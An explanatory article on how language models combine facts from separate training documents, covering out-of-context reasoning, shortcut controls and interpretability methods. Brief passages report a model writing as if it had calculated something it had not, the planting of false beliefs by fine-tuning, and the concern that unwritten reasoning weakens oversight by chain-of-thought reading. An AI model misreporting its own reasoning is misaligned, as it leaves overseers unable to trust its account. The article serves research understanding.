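# How language models come to know things that no single training document states

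## What it means for a model to know something no document says

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text of its own. Some of its correct answers appear in none of the documents it learned from but follow from facts scattered across several of them. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) introduces it with a trivia question: who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?

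In Evans's example, the user adds an instruction to answer immediately, without thinking, and the model correctly replies with only a name, Camilo José Cela. Swift was born on 13 December 1989, and the official page *The Nobel Prize in Literature 1989* names Cela, a Spanish novelist, as that year's winner. There is no reason for a biography that gives Swift's birth date to mention Cela, or for a page about his prize to mention an American singer.

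Evans compares the immediate reply with a longer reply to the same question. In the longer one, the model writes that Swift was born in 1989, that the 1989 literature prize went to Cela, and that the answer is Cela. Anyone can check each of these sentences, whereas the immediate reply contains only the name. The answer depends on the year 1989, but that year appears in neither the question nor the immediate reply.

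Reading a model's training text may not reveal everything the model knows, because the model may also know things that follow from the text but are not stated in it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact from the training data. Other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, may still contain evidence from which a model might infer the fact.

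### From training text to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a computer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the computer slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model gets better at predicting how it ends by picking up, in some form, the fact that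 Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Models can recite some passages word for word, but the weights are only numbers and contain no file of sentences that anyone could search.

Developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of texts. One common kind of fine-tuning uses instructions and questions paired with suitable responses, which teaches the model to answer requests rather than just continue the text. Researchers also use fine-tuning in experiments, where they teach a model facts they choose and then test what it can do with them.

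A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt, the text a user submits, changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from that context. The information in an answer can therefore come from the weights, where training stored it, or from the context window, which holds the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

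Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a revised one, called the hidden state for that position at that layer. A layer can also use the hidden states of earlier positions, so the computation at the end of a question can depend on a name near its beginning. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

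A forward pass is one run of the text through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The layers run in a fixed order, and in the standard design each runs once per pass, which limits how much computation can go into a single token. To produce more text, the model adds the new token to the context and runs again. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most likely first token is "Charles", and once that is in the context, the most likely next token is "Darwin".

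This loop explains why written steps can help. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. When the model writes "1989", the year joins the context, and every later forward pass can use it just as it uses the user's words. In an immediate reply, the model has no written year to use, so it has to get from Swift to Cela before it outputs the first piece of Cela's name.

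The Swift question has a structure that turns up throughout this research. "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" is a one-hop fact, a single stored relation between two things. So is "Cela won the 1989 literature prize". The question that joins them is a two-hop question, because its answer requires one fact and then a second fact applied to the result of the first. If *b* takes a person to a birth year and *n* takes a year to its literature laureate, the question asks for

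*n*(*b*(Taylor Swift)) = *n*(1989) = Camilo José Cela.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues note that models often fail such questions when they must answer immediately, even when they can answer both of the one-hop questions separately. A model, like a person, can therefore know two facts without having combined them.

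### Three places where the inference can happen

When an answer needs two facts from separate documents, the model has to combine them. This can happen in the text it writes, in a forward pass, or during training, as the weights change.

A model's inference is easiest to follow when the model writes out the steps. Asked about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may write that the performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono. Both facts come from the weights, but the model retrieves them one at a time and writes down the bridge entity, John Lennon, in between. Balesni and colleagues care about such small puzzles because they bear on whether people can supervise models by reading what they write. If models had to write out even two-step inferences, any complicated plan would have to appear in the text.

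Reading the steps is not a perfect check. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number that it could not easily calculate. Claude sometimes wrote as if it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one in its internal computation.

The same work by Anthropic gives a good example for the forward pass. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the network, they found active features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and these fed into others for the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Swapping the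 state should have made no difference if the answer had rested on a bare association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers call this latent reasoning, meaning that the model works through the steps internally without writing them out. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts. The intervention is still much stronger evidence of such reasoning than the correct answer alone, which a model could give merely because it had met the question in training.

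In the remaining case, the inference is at least partly complete before anyone asks a question. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and various known cities. The model could then identify the place as Paris, although no training document identified it and the prompt contained no distances. Evans suggests only that part of the reasoning in such cases may happen during training, as the model compresses its training data. A single location predicts all the distances, so the model need not memorize thousands of them separately. Training that rewards correct predictions can therefore favour weights that treat City 50337 as being where Paris is.

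A single answer can draw on inference in more than one of these places. The fine-tuned model could also answer questions about common foods in City 50337, although no distance table mentions food. Training presumably supplied the link to Paris, which the model then had to combine with its knowledge of French cooking when it was asked. Even a fully written chain of thought consists of many forward passes, each of which includes some unwritten computation. Anyone can read the written steps, but observing latent reasoning requires access to the network's internals and the tools to interpret them. If training has already built an inference into the weights, there may be no intermediate step to observe when the model answers.

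### Definitions of out-of-context reasoning

Evans defines out-of-context reasoning as occurring when a model "reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning" but that reasoning does not appear in the context window. In-context reasoning, such as a written chain of thought, does show its intermediate steps there. Out-of-context reasoning includes latent inference in the forward pass and inference during training. It may be deductive, as in the Swift example, or probabilistic, as when a model infers a location from many distances.

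Read literally, this definition allows the premises to be anywhere, including in the prompt. Evans's examples include arithmetic done without written steps, such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), where the prompt contains every number the model needs. In an earlier talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans used a stricter version, in which the premises are in separate training documents and not in the prompt, and the model uses no chain of thought. The stricter version better suits the question of what a model knows beyond its documents, because a sum in the prompt tests calculation and reveals little about what the model learned from its training text. In this sense, out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion that requires reasoning when neither the premises nor the steps appear in the prompt or the output.

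Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) define out-of-context reasoning differently. Their definition in *Taken out of context*, which was the first, is based on influence. A model reasons out of context if a training document *d* influences its output on a prompt *x*, when the connection between *d* and *x* is not obvious and seeing it takes real understanding of both. In their main illustration, one document states that a company named Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The model is asked how Latent AI's system would respond to "What's the weather like today?", in a prompt that mentions neither Pangolin nor German. A model that has combined the two documents replies in German.

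Here the model acts on a conclusion without ever stating it. This extends the idea in a way that matters, since people mostly want knowledge so they can use it, but it also makes it less clear what counts. Berglund and colleagues concede that essentially all reasoning by language models counts to some degree, because all of it draws on information from outside the prompt.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues train a model on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then test it on *a* < *c* without showing it those statements again. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define the ability more broadly, as deducing implications by associating concepts, even concepts with no causal link between them. Their definition includes false conclusions as well as true ones. Two papers on "out-of-context reasoning"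 may therefore test quite different abilities, and results obtained under one definition may not hold under another.

### What "know" means here

Completing a sentence that states a fact is weak evidence that a model knows the fact. A good deal of research has relied on this test, giving a model "The capital of Germany is" and checking for "Berlin". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that the same model may complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". In that case, it produced "Berlin" by repeating a familiar string of words, which hardly counts as knowing the capital.

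Stricter tests check whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrased questions and whether it knows related facts. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They trace such demands to philosophical definitions of knowledge. One definition, which they draw from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, counts a belief only if it is part of a coherent system, in which whoever believes a proposition also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. By this definition, a model that had both facts about 1989 but missed the question about Swift and the Nobel Prize would not properly know the two facts. No human meets this standard either. A more practical definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from J. L. Austin, requires only that a belief support correct predictions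 about relevant matters with some probability.

The practical definition fits this research best. By this definition, a model knows who won the prize in Swift's birth year if it reliably gives the right name, however the question is worded, and can use that answer in further questions, such as which language the laureate wrote in. The model does not need a stored sentence that pairs the singer with the novelist. Such a sentence would not be enough either, since a model might recite it but fail when the wording changed.

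Fierro and colleagues discuss the older view that knowledge needs a justification, and they mention tracing an answer back to the training data as one possible way to provide it. This is awkward for an inferred answer like "Cela", which two documents justify only when taken together, and only for someone who already sees how they connect.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an accuracy score cannot show whether a model remembered a correct answer or reasoned its way to it. The paper treats recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, distinguished by how much the model has to transform the information. Evans calls the answer to the Swift question "probably not memorized". The "probably" is needed because a quiz page in the training data could have paired Swift with Cela, which would let a model give the right name without using the year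 1989.

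## How to tell inference from recall

A model can often answer a two-hop question correctly from much weaker clues than a quiz page that states the whole answer. Researchers call any route to the right answer that skips the intermediate step a shortcut. Real-world two-hop questions offer so many shortcuts that one correct answer is only weak evidence of inference.

### Right answers without the intermediate step

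The question "Where is the maker of Fanta headquartered?" is meant to be answered in two steps, from Fanta to the Coca-Cola Company and from the company to Atlanta. A model can skip the company if "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appeared together often enough in its training text for it to learn a direct association between the two names. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) list this pair among their examples of frequent co-occurrence in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*. They searched English Wikipedia for the first and last entity in each of 3,000 questions with two to four steps, and the two appeared together in more than two thirds of cases.

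The same kind of association can also produce wrong answers. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" often appears near "Canada". The Fanta answer could also come from co-occurrence and be right only by chance.

A second shortcut is to give the most common answer of the right type. In one question, Ju and colleagues ask for the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and the expected answer is the United States. A model that gave this answer for every business leader would get the question right even if it had not learned who ran Twitter.

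Researchers can calculate in advance how accurate a model would be if it relied only on such shortcuts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) does this for 6,133 two-hop questions. In 528 of them, the first and last entities also appeared together in a one-hop fact in the training set, so direct association could account for an accuracy of 8.6%. A separate baseline always picks the most common person, place or occupation, depending on the question. A model's score is evidence of inference only to the extent that it exceeds both baselines.

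A model can sometimes answer a two-step question from only a fragment of it. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" should require John Lennon as the bridge entity. Removing "the performer of" leaves "The spouse of Imagine is", which makes no sense. If a model still completes it with "Yoko Ono", it is probably relying on a link between the song and Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used this check to filter its test questions. It also used "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song and detects models that simply name a famous spouse. A question stayed in the test only if the model failed to give the answer to either fragment. Of 82,020 questions built from the public database Wikidata, between 70,334 and 74,056 remained, depending on the model, so models could answer roughly 10 to 14% of the questions from a fragment.

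A subtler case is a question that only looks as if it has two hops. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" The phrase "17th US president" appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model may treat it as another name for him and then have only one fact to look up.

### The compositionality gap

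Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model that cannot name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may be unable to combine the two facts, or it may never have learned one of them. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced a measure meant to separate these cases. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both of the component questions correctly:

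gap = (questions with both one-hop answers right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both one-hop answers right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on a set of 20 chains. The model answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, so its gap was 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. With a different wording it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. The models in this test typically erred by stopping at the bridge entity, for instance by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

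The original finding concerned GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models that first appeared in 2020. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) recounts how Press and colleagues asked these models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts they could state separately. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that making a model larger does not by itself solve the problem.

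Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on newer models, with four tasks that ranged from finding the birth year of a book's author to simple arithmetic. Size helped, with the gap falling from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion, though the model with 70 billion weights did as well as the largest. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. But o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so we can learn little from its result about what a model can combine without writing.

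The gap counts an answer reached by a shortcut as a success, which makes models look better at combining facts than they are. It also counts a fact as known after one correct answer, which can make them look worse. A model may answer a component question correctly by luck, or only in one wording, and then fail the two-hop question because it never reliably knew the fact.

Yu, Xing and colleagues estimated the size of the second error in *Composition Collapse* (2026). They kept a question only if the model answered the component questions correctly and also gave consistent, correct answers to several paraphrases of each underlying fact. The extra check removed 15 to 44% of the cases that the usual test would have kept. The measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, so unstable knowledge explained some of the failures, but far from all.

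Models that know the same facts can differ widely in how well they combine them. The study's simplest questions ask which of two events came first, so they need two facts but have no bridge entity. Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 had almost equally stable knowledge of the dates, but Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 admissible questions, while DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but chance or missing facts can't easily explain a gap this large.

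### SOCRATES

To deal with the first flaw, researchers need questions that offer no shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test set for this purpose, called SOCRATES. One of their example questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many pages must mention both her and the United States, so a model could connect the two without using her birth year.

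Constructing a question starts with choosing which relations to combine. Some pairs of relations lead back to their starting point, as when a person's birth year leads to a country that is also the person's own. Other pairs connect things that writers have little reason to mention together, as in the question about Swift and the literature prize. Choosing pairs of the second kind removes many shortcuts before anyone checks the documents.

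The next step is to search for co-occurrence. Yang and colleagues excluded a question if its first entity and its answer might have appeared together in training text. The bridge entity must still appear with each of them, or the model could not have learned the two facts.

A question can pass this search and still be easy to guess. One question in the set that Ju and colleagues searched asks for the capital of the country where the footballer Nick Rimando's sport originated, which is London. They found no text that mentioned both Rimando and London, but anyone asked to name a capital city without further information might well guess London. The last stage therefore removes questions whose answers a model could guess, including from only part of the question.

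Yang and colleagues measure latent composability on the remaining questions, which were chosen to exclude shortcuts. Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing any steps, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts. It is the complement of the compositionality gap, so a model with a latent composability of 30% has a gap of 70% on the same questions.

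The best models tested, which date from 2024, reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the measure includes only questions whose component facts the model knows. The models also did considerably better when they could write a chain of thought, which confirms that they had the facts and could combine them that way.

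The difference between countries and years is the most informative part of this result, and a single average over all the questions would have hidden it. Testing only countries would have suggested that 2024 models combined facts well, while testing only years would have suggested that they hardly did so at all. The Swift question is of the harder kind because its bridge is a year. Later models do far better on comparable questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly in Greenblatt's tests.

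The method's weak point is the search. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders search public text, which is a reasonable but inexact substitute. Ju and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between co-occurrence rates in Wikipedia and those in Dolma, a large public training corpus. A search for names will also miss a page that refers to Taylor Swift only as "the singer of *Shake It Off*". Balesni and colleagues consider filtering at this scale so difficult that they draw no firm conclusions about memorization from tests on real facts.

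A strict search excludes some questions that a model may answer by reasoning. "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together, so a test like SOCRATES would have to exclude the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Yet Anthropic's experiment on that question showed that the model did use the intermediate step. A shared document makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that the model used it.

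To find out which route a model takes to an answer, Ju and colleagues used knowledge editing, a family of methods that alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Suppose a model answers that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and an edit changes the host to France. Asked which continent will host the Games, a model that gets the continent from the host country should now answer Europe. If it still answers Asia, it may be using a direct association between the Games and Asia. Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures to such shortcuts. However, editing often failed for other reasons, so an unchanged answer is not a clear sign of a shortcut. A changed answer is more useful, because it is hard to explain unless the model used the edited fact.

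Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by combining well-known facts in unusual ways. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, which few writers would have reason to mention alongside him. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt acknowledges that this design limits the variety of the questions. Most of them involve numbers, such as ages, atomic numbers and years, and the SOCRATES results show that generalizing from one kind of bridge to another is risky.

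### Invented facts

Researchers can instead use synthetic facts, which they make up and teach to a model by fine-tuning, so that no earlier document can contain them. Balesni and colleagues created 693 chains of two facts about fictional characters. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers taught the model the two facts in separate documents and then asked it which city Russ's spouse was born in.

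For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the model the task. The other 243 were the test, and the model saw only their individual facts. No page on the internet and no fine-tuning document links Russ to Showing. Keeping the facts in separate documents still matters, because a document that contained both could teach the model to go straight from Russ to Showing.

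Guessing is still possible, because the model has learned the names of the fictional cities. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the right answers with random ones. They measured the loss, which is lower the more probable the model considers a given answer. For a question *q* with the answer *a*, it is

loss(*q*, *a*) = −log *p*(*a* | *q*).

They calculated the loss for the true answers and again after shuffling the answers among the test questions, so that Russ's question might be paired with the birthplace of someone else's spouse. A model that has only learned which names are cities, or that gives one city a high probability whatever the question, will give the true and shuffled answers similar probabilities. Only a model with some information about this particular chain should give the true answer a higher probability. The comparison is also more sensitive than accuracy, since it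 can detect a slight preference for the right city even when the model ranks another city first.

Under these conditions, success is very strong evidence of inference, but failure is harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues mostly found failure, with accuracy at chance when both facts were synthetic. This might mean that models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps. It might also mean that a few rounds of fine-tuning leave facts in a form that is harder to use than knowledge from pretraining, where the same fact appears in many settings.

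Some evidence supports the second reading. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete those sentences almost perfectly. But when given the prompt "- Capital of X:", one copy produced the right city 0% of the time and the other 97.7% of the time. The only difference was that the second copy had earlier practised on other facts written in five different forms, including questions and dialogues. Training the first copy four times as long did not help. A model can evidently have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it because of the words at the end of the request.

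Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model was trained on new individuals, its knowledge of the old ones initially collapsed rapidly, while it learned very little about the new ones. Including some of the old material in the fine-tuning data reduced the damage.

Balesni and colleagues partly anticipated such objections. They wrote each question and answer in 30 different ways, and their models could use the facts well when allowed to write out the steps. They also point to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that goes from B to A. Researchers have found it in both pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are not so different.

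Success with a chain of thought shows that the model has learned these facts, but it leaves open whether the model could use facts from pretraining more easily when it can't write out the steps. A model that writes "Russ is married to Hay" can then complete a sentence about Hay much like those it trained on. Without written steps, it has to look up Hay's birthplace from whatever internal representation of Hay the first fact has produced, and no training example gave it practice at doing that for Hay.

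How researchers teach a model a fact strongly affects how it uses that fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 varied documents for each invented fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents presented 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the normal temperature for baking cakes. The model went on to use the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and it defended the claim when challenged. The model's internal representations of such facts also usually resembled those of genuine knowledge, except when the claims contradicted basic science, as a false law of gravity does. Fine-tuned facts can therefore behave much like pretrained ones, but this result came from training on far more, and more varied, text than 30 paraphrases of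 a fact.

A test that uses real facts can produce a false success, because nobody can rule out every shortcut the model might have taken. If the facts are invented, the model may fail only because of how it was taught them, even though it can make the inference. These false failures are the more dangerous error for anyone who supervises models by reading their reasoning, because they suggest that a model must write down steps it could take silently.

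Combining an invented fact with a real one avoids much of the problem. Balesni and colleagues, who adapted this design from earlier work, taught a model that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no pretraining text could have connected him to the person, who was invented for the experiment. Models answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any steps, well above the random-answer baseline. This shows that models can sometimes combine separately learned facts, but not how often they do so when both facts come from pretraining.

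## What happens inside a model that combines two facts

A model's answers can show that it combined two facts, but not how. To find out, researchers examine the hidden states the model computes between the question and the answer.

A hidden state can use information only from its own position in the text and earlier ones. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model therefore doesn't have the full description of John Lennon, "the performer of Imagine", until it reaches the word "Imagine". If the model works in two steps, it should form a representation of Lennon there and pass it to the last word, "is". At that position, it still has to look up his spouse and predict her name as the next word.

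In every layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, then processes the information at each position separately.

### Reading a hidden state

None of the numbers in a hidden state is labelled "John Lennon". The simplest tool for interpreting them is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final conversion into next-token probabilities to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there:

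lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

Here norm rescales the hidden state, the matrix *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the name "John" becomes much more probable at "Imagine", the hidden state there probably contains something about Lennon.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, some of whom later built SOCRATES, used the logit lens in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They tested three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For this prompt, the recall score was the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gave to the first token of Wonder's name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

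To test the first hop, the researchers changed the description so that it no longer referred to Wonder, for instance by replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller". If a model identifies the singer, its recall score for Wonder should be higher on the original prompt than on the changed one. Chance alone would produce this result half the time. In the best layer, it occurred in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest.

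Yang and colleagues tested the second hop by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop prompt with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the recall score, to see whether evoking Wonder more strongly made the two sets of probabilities more alike. This test works even when the model is wrong about Wonder's mother, because it compares the model only with itself. The probabilities became more alike in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, in order of model size, where chance would again give 50%.

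The first hop therefore improved with size and the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink in the GPT-3 models that Press and colleagues tested. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap did narrow between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, so the GPT-3 result does not hold for all models.

Some types of question gave much stronger results than these averages. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) met the researchers' standard for strong evidence of both hops. The paper's abstract says the model used the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts of those types, but the threshold for both hops together was 64%, which is 80% for one hop multiplied by 80% for the other. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a given president passed this threshold in all three models.

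These percentages also count any increase, however slight. The 78% for the first hop means only that the description moved the model toward the bridge entity in 78% of cases, not that the model had identified it that often. On the other hand, the test examines one layer at a time and one possible route, so it may miss reasoning that the model spreads over several layers.

### The route through the layers

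The logit lens often gives unreadable results in early layers, where hidden states do not yet have the format that the final conversion requires. In activation patching, which avoids this problem, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes.

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt, where it replaced the hidden state of a placeholder at the end. The prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, before the placeholder. If the model then names John Lennon and describes him, the copied state contained enough information to identify him, even if the logit lens did not reveal him.

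To trace how this information reaches the last word, the researchers blocked attention from "is" back to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers at a time. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, those layers had carried information it needed. The researchers also looked for signs of Lennon at the last word.

The results for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, which has 40 layers, give a rough timetable for questions that it answered correctly:

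| What the researchers detected | Position | Average layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity | End of the description ("Imagine") | 7.7 | 49% |
| Information arriving from the description | Last word ("is") | 15.5 | 82% |
| The final answer | Last word | 16.9 | 71% |
| An MLP favouring the output token over all others | Last word | 33.1 | 69% |

The other five models showed broadly the same order. The rows do not all describe the same questions, because none of the tools detected its stage every time. The model answered all the questions in the first row correctly, but Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only about half of them. In the other half, the tool may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer some other way. Biran and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds and think other routes most likely exist.

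They also expected longer chains to work similarly, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the final answer can become readable before the first bridge entity. They applied Patchscopes to two small models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops. Two-hop questions showed the expected order. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at its own position only at layer 5.6.

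An answer that appears before the first step cannot come from that step. It might be a guess based on the question's wording or a familiar association, which the slower reasoning then confirms or overrides. To test whether these early traces matter, Liu and colleagues disturbed the early layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few words did more damage than disturbing the subject of the question. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disturbing the last few words did much less damage. Llama 3 therefore seems to have relied less on the early guess, but two small models are weak evidence of a trend.

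### Bridges that form too late

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both one-hop questions correctly. Using Patchscopes, they still found the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of these failures, depending on the model. In many of the failures, then, the model had evidently completed the first hop and gone wrong afterwards.

The proposed explanation for the failures is that the model had too few suitable layers left to look up the second fact. In the one-hop prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name is present from the start, so early layers can contribute to finding his spouse. In the two-hop prompt, the model can look up the spouse only after it has formed a representation of Lennon, and by then the layers that hold the fact may have already run. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity, such as Lennon, first appeared at layer 8.9 on average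 in correct cases and at layer 11.9 in failures. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

Back-patching tests this explanation more directly. The researchers run the question once and record a hidden state from a later layer. They then run the same question again and insert that state at the same position in an earlier layer. A state that already represents Lennon now passes through layers that, in the first run, came before that representation had formed. This gives the model more processing without changing its weights or hinting at the answer.

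Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which position the researchers patched. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so a few repairs may have been lucky. Nobody could achieve these repair rates in practice, because nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. Still, the results show that in many failures the model's weights contained everything it needed, but the order of its layers prevented it from answering correctly.

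Finding the bridge late probably explains only some of the failures. In the Llama models, patching the last word fixed more failures than patching the end of the description (47% versus 39% in Llama 3 8B). This suggests that the second lookup often fails even after information about the bridge has arrived.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts and found that the bridge entity had formed by layer 5. When the model trains on a single fact, its lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. The upper layers are therefore never trained to look up that fact from a hidden representation of an entity, as two-hop questions require. Zhang and colleagues then trained the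 upper layers to do this, using the same single facts in the form of hidden states instead of words. The model did substantially better on two-hop questions it had previously failed, as did a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers again.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Patching works best when researchers already suspect what they will find, such as a representation of Lennon. An attribution graph can reveal steps that nobody guessed. It is a diagram of the concepts active in a model during one prompt and how they affect one another.

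In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it answers the Dallas question. Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. For each prompt, the researchers traced how strongly the active features affected one another and the output, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

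The replacement model only approximates Claude, and it uses Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had two branches. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas in one, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city in the other. Together, they made "Austin" the likely output. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

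To change the answer to "Sacramento", the researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then ran the original prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated. Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

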